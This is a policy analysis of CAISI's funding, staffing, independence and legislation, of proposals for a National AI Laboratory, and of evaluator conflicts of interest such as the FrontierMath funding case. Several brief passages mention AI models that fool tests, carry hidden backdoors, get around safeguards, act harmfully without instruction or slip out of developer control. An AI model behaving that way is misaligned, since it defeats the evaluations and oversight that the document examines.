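These are estimates of what the money could buy, not counts of actual staff. IFP applies one salary to everyone, which is too high for office workers and too low for senior researchers. It allows only about $1 million of a $15 million budget for computing, which long tests of AI agents could use up quickly. IFP also wants CAISI to grow, and some of the evaluation organizations it consulted might win contracts if CAISI did. Still, the $27 million request is close to IFP's lower estimate, which suggests the White House had a similar minimum in mind.

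MITRE, a contractor, runs two AI centers that have an estimated 52 full-time staff each and are getting twice CAISI's yearly appropriation. About 30 CAISI specialists, who already have their own tests to run, could review some of MITRE's work but could not follow all of it closely. IFP's list of jobs does not include supervising outside centers. Current proposals would add more supervisory duties, including overseeing a new national AI laboratory and licensing private auditors.

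The Commerce Department could find some money for CAISI without waiting for Congress. IFP points to NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of which is flexible, and to a departmental fund for one-time expenses. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run evaluations, which would suit an agency that needs an expert to check a contractor's work a few times a year.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit NIST Foundation. Companies and charities could help pay for fellowships and partnerships at CAISI, though Congress would still have to fund its core work. This would create a new conflict of interest, since AI developers could donate to a foundation that supports the center testing their models. The foundation could reduce this conflict by refusing gifts from companies whose models CAISI tests.

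### Why hiring is hard

More money would help CAISI only if it could find the experts it needs. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to be able to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty."

Federal pay scales cap most salaries. NIST can pay senior scientists more through special appointments, but an AI company can also offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary.

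Hiring is also slow. The research group LawAI found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers who work in the United States.

Each of the faster ways to bring in experts has limits. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone and share the cost with the person's employer, but the employer cannot be a for-profit company. CAISI could therefore borrow a researcher from Carnegie Mellon but not from OpenAI. That researcher would have to stay out of any review of Carnegie Mellon's work. Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants, including from companies, but not to do what regular employees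 already do. A third option, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost.

The rules on personal conflicts of interest are another obstacle. Many AI researchers own shares, stock options or rights to future shares in their employer. A recruit may have to sell these or stay out of some of the work. LawAI found that people are especially reluctant to sell for a short government job, and that restrictions after they leave can interfere with their next job.

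These rules guard against a real danger and should be kept. But they most restrict people who recently worked at a leading developer, who are also the most likely to know how a new model could fool a test. Recusal is a poor alternative in a team of five. If one member can't work on OpenAI's models and another can't work on Google's, the other three have to do much of the most important work.

Contracting out the testing does not avoid these problems, because hiring even a few good reviewers requires the same slow process. As of September 30, 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring.

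### Leadership and control in 2026

CAISI began the year as a technical office that mostly answered to NIST and ended it with much closer ties to the White House. In April, the administration chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, then removed him after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. Lutnick also invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI in April, according to a Commerce official whose account appeared in October.

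In May, the Commerce Department took down part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI and its security, on June 2. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, summarized the order in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. The order requires the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." The head of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

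The NSA knows more about real attacks than any civilian office, can keep a dangerous result secret, and adds to the expertise available in government. These are good reasons to give it this work, but an agency that sponsors an unclassified research center may be unable to use that expertise, because its staff and contractors may lack the clearances to see the results. CAISI can publish its methods, so others can find its mistakes.

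A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On June 26, Budd wrote about reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The halt was only partial, although the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research." NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and its list of publications has later items on GLM-5.3, another model from the same Chinese company, and on joint work with CAISI's British counterpart. In October CAISI published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent does something harmful without being told to, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices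 for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). So CAISI was still working with two of the agencies in charge of the classified tests.

Which assessments are published matters as much as how many. Both assessments of individual models that NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models. If the administration keeps releasing those and withholds tests of American models, the public could get a lopsided picture even if every published report is accurate.

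CAISI also had little influence on the biggest decisions. Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI staff appear to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders then fought over what to do. The FAR requires only that expertise be available to a sponsor, and it cannot ensure that anyone uses that expertise.

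CAISI has had no permanent director since Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

By September 30, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST said the center's tasks under the AI Action Plan still applied, so its work seems to have changed little.

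In October, the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story by the news site The Information. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Formally, CAISI still reports to the director of NIST.

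Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. CAISI has few defenses against this because it has no permanent director, no law specifically establishing it, and a budget that depends on the administration's support. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who asked for a change to a report.

The other view is that CAISI had been independent but ignored. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring CAISI more attention and money. Kratsios had already told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, and he is better placed than a NIST manager to get them.

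Both views could be right, since the White House can listen to CAISI more and also control it more. For someone who needs CAISI to judge a contractor's work, the loss of independence matters more. The FAR calls for an objective evaluation, and officials who answer to the White House may find it hard to criticize a center that the White House has promoted, such as MITRE's drone project under the Genesis Mission. Advising the White House would also take senior officials away from testing, and three of them would be about a tenth of the staff that $15 million supports.

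### H.R. 9363

The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, and a later secretary could close it. H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would put the center into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on June 18 with four co-sponsors. The House science committee replaced the text with an amended version and approved it 29 to 0 later that month.

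The new text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization permits Congress to spend the money but does not provide it. By IFP's model, $20 million would support 44 people, 11 more than under the 2026 budget and 15 fewer than under the president's request. The law would expire five years after it took effect.

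The Commerce Secretary could appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. They would make a real difference to an office of this size and could review several outside centers if that were their main job. Higher pay would not solve the problems of clearances or of recruits who own shares in AI companies.

CAISI's director could publish its evaluations but would not have to. Information from a developer would be exempt from public records requests, and CAISI could release it only with the developer's consent. No government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections might persuade companies to share more, which matters because testing would remain voluntary. They would also make it easier for CAISI to publish a report on a Chinese model that anyone can download than on an American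 model that it can test only with the company's help.

The bill applies the consent rule to any organization with a proven ability to "develop or evaluate" the relevant AI systems, which could include an outside testing laboratory as well as a developer. If a laboratory gave CAISI its data for review and CAISI found serious errors, the laboratory might be able to keep that data from the public. Congress could fix this by limiting the rule to developers' secrets.

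The committee's version drops the duty to publish standards and guidelines that was in the original U.S. House text of June 16, and the requirement to consult AI developers before doing so. It adds that publications should go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director thinks practicable. That review could catch technical mistakes and make political editing more awkward, but the exception gives the director wide discretion. The director has no fixed term or protection from dismissal under the bill, so an administration could still remove one after four days.

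According to its record of the session, the House Science Committee also added work by adopting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and the study of AI that carries out AI research. Obernolte withdrew amendments to raise the budget to $100 million and lift the limit of 15 experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew one on funding and the repayment of loans.

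Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but said nobody yet knew the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure. Transformer's sources attributed the low figure to a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

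In early August, Modern Action, a site that tracks bills, still listed the committee vote as the latest step. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

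## The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI enough money for about 44 people. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington non-profit, makes a more ambitious proposal in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. It wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC for measuring AI and to have CAISI judge the center's work. This would give Commerce access to hundreds of AI specialists, most of them working for a contractor.

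### Tasks, size and timetable

The federation wrote the plan after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. By its count, nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce. The laboratory would take on much of the technical work behind them:

- developing tests whose results predict how well a model performs in real use;
- turning those tests into benchmarks and international standards;
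- looking for security flaws in American and foreign models, such as hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and ways around a model's safeguards;
- advising on which AI models and chips might need export controls.

The laboratory would also help write guidelines for federal agencies that buy AI and respond quickly to urgent security problems. It would not need to train large models of its own, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing finished models takes millions of dollars of computing a year.

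The federation proposes two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller is a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC. The full laboratory would cover all the tasks, and the federation compares it to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

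Under the proposal, Commerce would set up the laboratory within two years. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and NIST's own took 17. If Commerce announced the laboratory in January 2027, it could expect to open it in mid-2028. The FAR rewrite would save little time, because it keeps the 90-day notice period.

### The case for hiring through a contractor

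The federation's main argument for using a contractor is that the civil service cannot hire the people it needs. The federation reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The top of the normal federal scale was $195,200 in 2025, so these salaries would be about $390,000 for new PhDs and $976,000 or more for senior researchers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the federal ceiling higher, at around $250,000, but still calls it a fraction of what companies pay.

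An FFRDC operator may pay more than the government does, but only if its budget allows. The Software Engineering Institute's budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 per person, including benefits, buildings and computers. That is less than the Institute for Progress (IFP) assumed for one CAISI employee's salary alone. At IFP's full cost of $454,300 per person, $130 million would pay for 286 people, and 700 people would cost $318 million. With the same budget, the laboratory could match the Software Engineering Institute's headcount or pay more than the government does, but not both.

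The federation also argues that, pay aside, a laboratory that let researchers publish might attract people who would never join the civil service. Many senior researchers in industry cannot choose their own problems or publish their results, and some have been looking for university jobs at much lower salaries. The federation does not estimate how many researchers a laboratory would attract. Their freedom to publish would also depend on the sponsor, and the White House reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Some of the work on security flaws and export controls would have to stay secret.

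A contractor could also hire researchers who own shares in AI companies, because the criminal statute on officials' financial interests does not cover a contractor's employees. The federation mentions such shareholdings as a complication for government hiring. Recruiting would be easier without the statute's safeguard, but Commerce would need to write a replacement into its agreement with the operator.

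### Answers to the legal conditions

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* sets ten conditions for a new center. The federation addresses four of them and describes the public notices that a fifth requires. It does not explain how costs would be kept reasonable, which is another of the conditions.

The first condition is that no existing source can meet the need. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Software Engineering Institute serves the Defense Department, that MITRE's cybersecurity center for NIST works on security, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI to speed up other science. Companies and universities do some of the work, but not all that Commerce needs. This is the best supported of the federation's answers, but NIST has already ordered $20 million of AI work from the MITRE center, including a project on drone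 factories. A critic could ask why a center that can take on that project cannot also test AI models. The federation acknowledges that Commerce would have to draw a clear line between that center and the proposed laboratory.

On steady funding, the federation says only that the laboratory may need continuing support from Congress. That is true, but Commerce cannot promise it.

The proposal has one sentence on who in government could evaluate the laboratory's work, and it names CAISI. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that it knows the subject, but it is less clear that it has enough staff and time to evaluate the laboratory in addition to doing its own testing.

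The FAR also requires the evaluation to be objective. The federation recommends that the laboratory and CAISI often exchange information and even staff, which would help CAISI understand the work. But a CAISI employee who has just spent a year at the laboratory, or who hopes for a better-paid job there, is a poor choice to judge it. CAISI also faces political pressure, since the White House has asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

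The federation says that Commerce and NIST must choose an appropriate operator, and that many universities and non-profits, including non-profits devoted to AI measurement, have relevant expertise. Several organizations could therefore do the work, but the operator must also be free of conflicts of interest. Organizations often learn to test advanced models by working with the companies that make them, and some testers depend on donors with views or investments of their own. There could be far fewer suitable operators than capable ones. The federation names no candidate and suggests no limit on an operator's income from AI developers. In 1986 the Defense Department drafted such limits for its missile defense institute before it chose an operator.

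Even an operator with no outside conflicts would face one within the laboratory's mission, which is both to look for flaws in American AI models and to help Commerce promote them abroad. If the laboratory found that a leading American model leaked customers' data, publishing the result would serve its testing mission but hurt export promotion. The FAR defines an organizational conflict by a contractor's other activities and relationships, so it may not cover a conflict that the sponsor writes into the contract. Commerce could leave export promotion out of the laboratory's mission, or bar its trade officials from reviewing test results before publication.

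The laboratory would also help write the standards for testing AI, so Commerce would need to bar the operator and its affiliates from selling tests based on those standards.

### One expert for every 21 contractors

CAISI's 2026 budget could support about 33 people. If the full laboratory had 700 staff, there would be one government expert for about every 21 contractor staff, even if CAISI did nothing but supervise the laboratory.

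The figure of 33 is an estimate from IFP's cost model, but NIST's own hiring plans suggest that the model is about right. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested an extra $16.05 million for CAISI and planned 34 new posts with it. IFP's model gives 35 for that amount. NIST would pay most of the new scientists $143,913 or $169,279, less than IFP assumed, and would spend more on contracts and equipment.

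The number of contractor staff per government expert depends heavily on who counts as an expert and how big the laboratory is. The table gives this ratio for three laboratory sizes: 700 people, the 286 that $130 million might really pay for, and a prototype of 60, which is one reading of "dozens." The last row counts everyone in NIST's AI program, including CAISI, as full-time equivalents.

| Government experts | Number | 700-person laboratory | 286-person laboratory | 60-person prototype |
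|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on its $10 million appropriation alone | 22 | 32 | 13 | 2.7 |
| CAISI with its 2026 budget, including the loan | 33 | 21 | 9 | 1.8 |
| CAISI under the president's 2027 request | 59 | 12 | 5 | 1.0 |
| All NIST AI staff in 2026 | 82 | 9 | 3 | 0.7 |

The last row is too generous because most of those people have their own research to do. The first row may be closest to the current situation, since CAISI's loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026.

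Supporters of the laboratory can reply that judging work takes fewer people than doing it. That is often true, but it depends on the task.

The argument is most convincing for rerunning an evaluation, which CAISI has already done with one of DeepSeek's published scores. If two people with the laboratory's code and the same model could rerun a major test and read a sample of the results in three weeks, checking 20 reports a year would take 120 person-weeks, or fewer than three full-time employees. Checking 80 would take about 11 employees, a third of CAISI's staff.

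Three weeks could be too short for a careful rerun. The Institute for Progress notes that a model's score increasingly depends on the software tools around it, so testers have to try different setups to find its full ability. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it got an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. If reviewers only reuse the laboratory's setup, they will repeat its mistakes. NIST expects CAISI to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 without the budget increase and eight with it, so even 20 careful reruns would add a lot of work.

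Checking whether a benchmark is valid can be much harder. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it made in partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A few chemists could find badly written questions in such a test within days. But they would need a safe experiment with human participants to find out whether a high score means that a model would help someone make a dangerous substance, and that might take as many people as writing the benchmark did. The federation wants the laboratory's tests to be "predictive of their performance on real-world tasks," and that kind of claim takes a lot of work to check.

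A new NIST platform could lower the cost of checking the laboratory's methods. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the agency will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. If CAISI tried the laboratory's methods on data the laboratory had never seen, it could learn whether the scores hold up on new questions, though not whether they predict real harm.

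Setting research priorities takes the fewest people, but they need deep expertise. The federation cites a panel from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should achieve and leave the methods to its scientists. Three or four people could do this for a staff of 700 if they knew the field as well as the laboratory's leaders. People with that knowledge are the senior researchers who earn five times the federal pay cap. Without a few of them in government, Commerce would probably approve whatever topics the laboratory suggested.

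A ratio of 21 to one doesn't rule out adequate supervision, but CAISI would need a dedicated supervisory team of perhaps 10 to 15 people. The federation does not propose such a team. The Department of Homeland Security has an office that manages its two FFRDCs, and Commerce could create a similar office to handle contracts and budgets, but it would still need scientists to judge the research.

### Too few experts to do the work

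The federation has to show that Commerce has too few AI experts to do the laboratory's work but enough to judge it. The federation proposes using a contractor because government hiring is slow and pay is low, but these problems also make it hard to recruit reviewers.

The laboratory could make the shortage worse. It would recruit people who know how to test advanced models and will work in the public interest for less than a company would pay, and many of CAISI's staff fit that description. If the laboratory paid more than CAISI, some would move there. David Bell warned President Kennedy about this effect in 1962.

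The Federation of American Scientists partly addresses the problem by suggesting that an expanded CAISI oversee the laboratory, but it does not mention the expansion when it responds to the expertise condition. CAISI has 33 people and the prototype would have about 60 contractors, so it would be safer for Commerce to enlarge CAISI before opening the prototype. Commerce could let the laboratory grow once CAISI had shown that it could find mistakes in the laboratory's reports.

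A laboratory that starts small could later hire more people for the same purpose without triggering the ten conditions again. Commerce could therefore win approval for 60 people and expand to 700 without proving its expertise until the five-year review. A staffing limit in the sponsoring agreement would prevent this.

### A larger CAISI

Commerce could instead do more of the work itself. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists paper by a fellow in an AI safety policy program, proposes this under the name CAISI+. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. IFP's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped CAISI falls within the range for running costs.

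Much of the setup money would go to secure computing. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model, so the fellow wants a facility cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by foreign governments. It could be fairly small, since other researchers have suggested that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate the leading models.

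CAISI+ would avoid having to supervise a contractor, because government employees would run the tests. The memo also includes outside checks that the laboratory plan lacks. GAO would assess the center after three years, and the National Academies would study whether its science was rigorous.

Hiring would remain difficult. The fellow recommends special hiring powers, higher pay scales and retention bonuses, while the laboratory plan cites federal hiring rules as the reason an expanded CAISI would not be enough. H.R. 9363 allows 15 better-paid experts, enough to fill only a small part of the 80 to 150 technical posts.

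CAISI+ would be exempt from the rules on contractors' conflicts of interest but would have conflicts of its own. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the power to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. The director might exaggerate dangers to gain influence, or play them down to keep the president's trust. The memo also suggests sharing some costs with technology companies, which could include companies whose models the center tests.

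With 150 technical staff, CAISI+ could supervise a 700-person laboratory with fewer than five laboratory employees for each of its own. But by then, Commerce would find it harder to argue that it needed the laboratory.

### A foundation with private money

The third option is a charity that raises private money for NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* uses the CDC Foundation as its model, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health programs since 1995. A NIST foundation could pay for fellowships, quick evaluations of new models and prizes for new benchmarks. The Institute for Progress supports the idea because larger appropriations would not remove federal hiring rules or the limits on how agencies work with companies.

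Donations to existing foundations show how conflicts of interest can arise. The National Football League gave money through a foundation for a National Institutes of Health study of brain disease, and critics alleged that the league tried to influence which researchers were chosen. Coca-Cola gave money to the CDC Foundation for work on obesity and diet. Both donors had a stake in the results, as an AI developer would in research on testing AI.

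The federation proposes that donors have no say over projects, disclose their interests and be named in the foundation's accounts. These rules are sensible, but they would not prevent the foundation from treating a donor leniently in the hope of another gift. They would also allow gifts from AI developers.

Charitable donors can create a subtler conflict of interest. The federation names Open Philanthropy and Eric and Wendy Schmidt among the largest donors to AI work. Open Philanthropy has also funded non-profits that could bid to run the laboratory. If one of them won and Open Philanthropy also paid for fellows at CAISI, the same donor would be supporting both the operator and some of the people judging it. CAISI could keep those fellows out of reviews of the laboratory.

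The federation does not expect a foundation to replace the laboratory, because a foundation would not give Commerce lasting technical capacity on the scale it needs.

### Action by Commerce and Congress

As of early December 2026, neither Commerce nor Congress appears to have taken up the proposal for a National AI Laboratory. The only program increase in NIST's 2027 budget request was for CAISI. A House spending bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A $130 million laboratory would use 18 percent of the $725 million.

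Congress has not settled the final amount. A stopgap law is funding the government until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Agencies generally cannot start new programs under such a law.

The idea of expanding CAISI has gone further, but on a much smaller scale. The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 is less than a third of the lowest running cost for CAISI+. Roll Call reported that Representative Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader AI bill that would write CAISI into law.

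A separate bill, the EPIC Act, would require Commerce to create the foundation as a non-profit called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology, according to the text from Senator Coons's office. The House version includes annual reports, independent audits and conflict-of-interest rules, and would let NIST transfer money to the foundation each year, according to congress.wiki's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*. AIP, a physics organization that follows science policy, described the board in an earlier version as 11 unpaid members from groups that included companies and investors. The conflict-of-interest rules would matter a good deal if the foundation had a similar board.

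Senator Christopher Coons introduced the Senate bill on April 1, 2025, and congress.wiki lists no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

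## Funding and independence at RAND, Epoch AI and METR

The Federation of American Scientists did not name an operator for its proposed laboratory, but RAND, Epoch AI and METR already do similar work. The RAND Corporation advises governments on policy and runs research centers for the US military. Epoch AI builds benchmarks and tracks progress in AI. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers could lose control of them.

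None of the three organizations relies on selling AI models for income, so none would be evaluating its own product. Their possible conflicts of interest come from the companies and donors they depend on.

### Four kinds of tie

An evaluator can have four kinds of ties to an AI developer or a donor. The table gives an example of each and an interpretation of how far the FAR's definition of an organizational conflict of interest covers it.

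| Tie | Example | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A developer pays for a benchmark | Yes, if the evaluator then judges that developer |
| Access | A developer shows an evaluator unreleased data and can stop doing so | Probably, as a relationship that could affect objectivity |
| Staff movement | An evaluator hires from a developer, or hopes to work for one | Mostly no, because the rules on personal conflicts deal with it |
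| Shared outlook | An evaluator and its donor agree about the dangers of AI | No, unless money or another relationship comes with it |

The definition refers to an organization's activities and relationships, which is broad enough to include dependence on access. But the specific rules in subpart 9.5 cover other situations, such as contractors evaluating their own products, so a contracting officer would have little guidance on how much dependence is too much.

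Gifts from charities are also hard to classify. A foundation that owns shares in an AI company has a financial stake in how that company's models score. An evaluator may also hesitate to publish results that would disappoint a foundation that believes AI is dangerous, even if that foundation has no financial stake. The definition could cover this second case because it includes potential conflicts, but an agency that read it so broadly would have trouble finding any non-profit to hire.

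### RAND and the House Science Committee

On December 14, 2023, about six weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists the signers as Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman; Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat; and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees. One of the subcommittee leaders, Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law.

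The lawmakers asked how NIST would fund and oversee outside research for the institute, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They also doubted the quality of the field, complaining of self-referential findings, too little rigorous criticism, and disagreement over what AI safety research covers, according to the summary of their letter in the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*. The lawmakers told NIST to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

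The complaint was partly about expertise. If specialists disagree about how to define and measure safety, an agency needs staff who can judge the methods themselves, because it can't rely on accepted methods to check a proposal. NIST was only starting to build its institute.

Press coverage focused on RAND. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quoted an anonymous AI policy professional who wondered how RAND could take money from Open Philanthropy and then get government money for the same kind of research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) said RAND had deep ties to technology billionaires and to people in effective altruism, a movement in which many see advanced AI as a serious danger. It also reported that RAND had an important advisory role in shaping Biden's order, which gave NIST much of its work on AI safety.

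A NIST spokesperson said that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities" and had made no decisions. The spokesperson did not say whether NIST officials had told committee staff at a November 2 briefing about plans to work with RAND, according to a copy of the same article (2023). Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels," according to AIPressRoom's copy of a WIRED article. On December 19, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for evaluating AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted the request.

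It is also unclear what NIST finally awarded RAND, if anything. Its award to Carnegie Mellon came in 2024.

The word "cooperative" in NIST's answer suggests an award outside the procurement rules, where the main safeguards include open competition and merit review. In merit review, independent experts score proposals. This works well for weeding out weak research, but less well when researchers in a small field share an outlook, because the reviewers may belong to the same circle as the applicants. The committee's complaint about self-referential findings points to that problem.

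Open Philanthropy's grants were the tie most likely to count as an organizational conflict. To decide whether they did, NIST would have had to ask what RAND would judge and whether RAND's findings could affect the donor's interests or RAND's next grant. The grants would raise little concern for a study of how to measure errors in AI tests, but more for a study of whether government should restrict advanced models if Open Philanthropy had paid RAND to work on that same question.

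RAND's advice on the executive order looks a little like a case of biased ground rules, since RAND helped shape the order and might then have received money to carry it out. But the FAR's drafting restrictions apply to the requirements for a particular purchase, and an order giving NIST a broad set of tasks is much further removed from any one award. Officials also have good reason to consult people who know the subject. The House Science Committee had itself invited RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to testify at a June 2023 hearing (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

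RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires investigators on federally funded health projects to complete training and disclose foreign and domestic financial interests related to their work. A similar rule for AI would reveal a researcher's shares in a developer but, like Carnegie Mellon's system for professors, would not cover the organization's reliance on a donor. RAND's military research centers must meet the stricter FFRDC condition, but that condition would not apply to a NIST grant to another part of RAND.

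### Who paid for FrontierMath

An AI developer funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark that would test the developer's own models. Epoch recruited mathematicians to write difficult, unpublished problems for it. The problems had to stay secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

Epoch published its first paper on the FrontierMath benchmark on November 7, 2024, without mentioning that OpenAI had supported it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, against a previous record of 2 percent. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch got OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership ahead of the o3 announcement and then updated the paper. The updated paper still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

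Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who worked on the benchmark did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. The details came out in January 2025 after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

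Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that the contract had limited what Epoch could say, but that Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train models on them, but only verbally. He also described a "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check the company's results independently.

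The held-out problem set did not exist yet. A commenter called bruce on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to a statement where Elliot Glazer, who led the project, said so. Epoch later explained that OpenAI would also own the held-out problems and would see the questions but not the solutions.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, but the arrangement could have helped the company even if it kept its promise. A developer that has a test and its answers can try several versions of a model on it and release the one that scores best, which its rivals cannot do. The released model's score would then be somewhat inflated.

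Held-out problems are a real improvement, but they detect only large differences. Suppose a model gets 25 percent on the main set and then takes 50 held-out problems of equal difficulty. The standard error of its score on those problems is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. If the model's true ability is 25 percent, chance alone could easily produce a held-out score anywhere from 13 to 37 percent. The check would expose a model that had memorized most of the answers, but it could miss a developer that had gained five points by repeatedly practicing on the main set.

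Withholding the solutions also offers less protection as models and their developers get better at mathematics, because a company can hire people to solve the questions. An evaluator that runs its tests on a company's servers has to send the company the questions even if it withholds the solutions. The company must then promise not to keep the questions, and someone has to be able to check that it hasn't kept them.

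If NIST had hired Epoch at the end of 2024 to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's, OpenAI's payments to Epoch would have created a clear risk of impaired objectivity. Epoch also expected more income from OpenAI, which had commissioned it to add even harder problems. OpenAI's access to the questions fits the definition of a conflict of interest less well, because it gave an advantage to the contractor's client rather than to the contractor. A contracting officer who checked only for the three usual kinds of conflict could have dealt with Epoch's income but missed OpenAI's access to the questions.

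The weakness in FrontierMath was in the contract, so a government mathematician could have read every question and found nothing wrong. To find it, NIST would have needed to ask who had paid for the benchmark, who owned it and who had seen the answers. NIST could then have easily avoided the weakness by commissioning its own secret problems or using FrontierMath only for models from other companies.

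Epoch promised to tell the public and future contributors clearly, and from the start, about industry sponsorship and data access. It contacted the mathematicians individually to answer their concerns. Disclosure lets contributors refuse to take part and readers discount a result, but it doesn't stop Epoch from taking money from companies whose models it measures.

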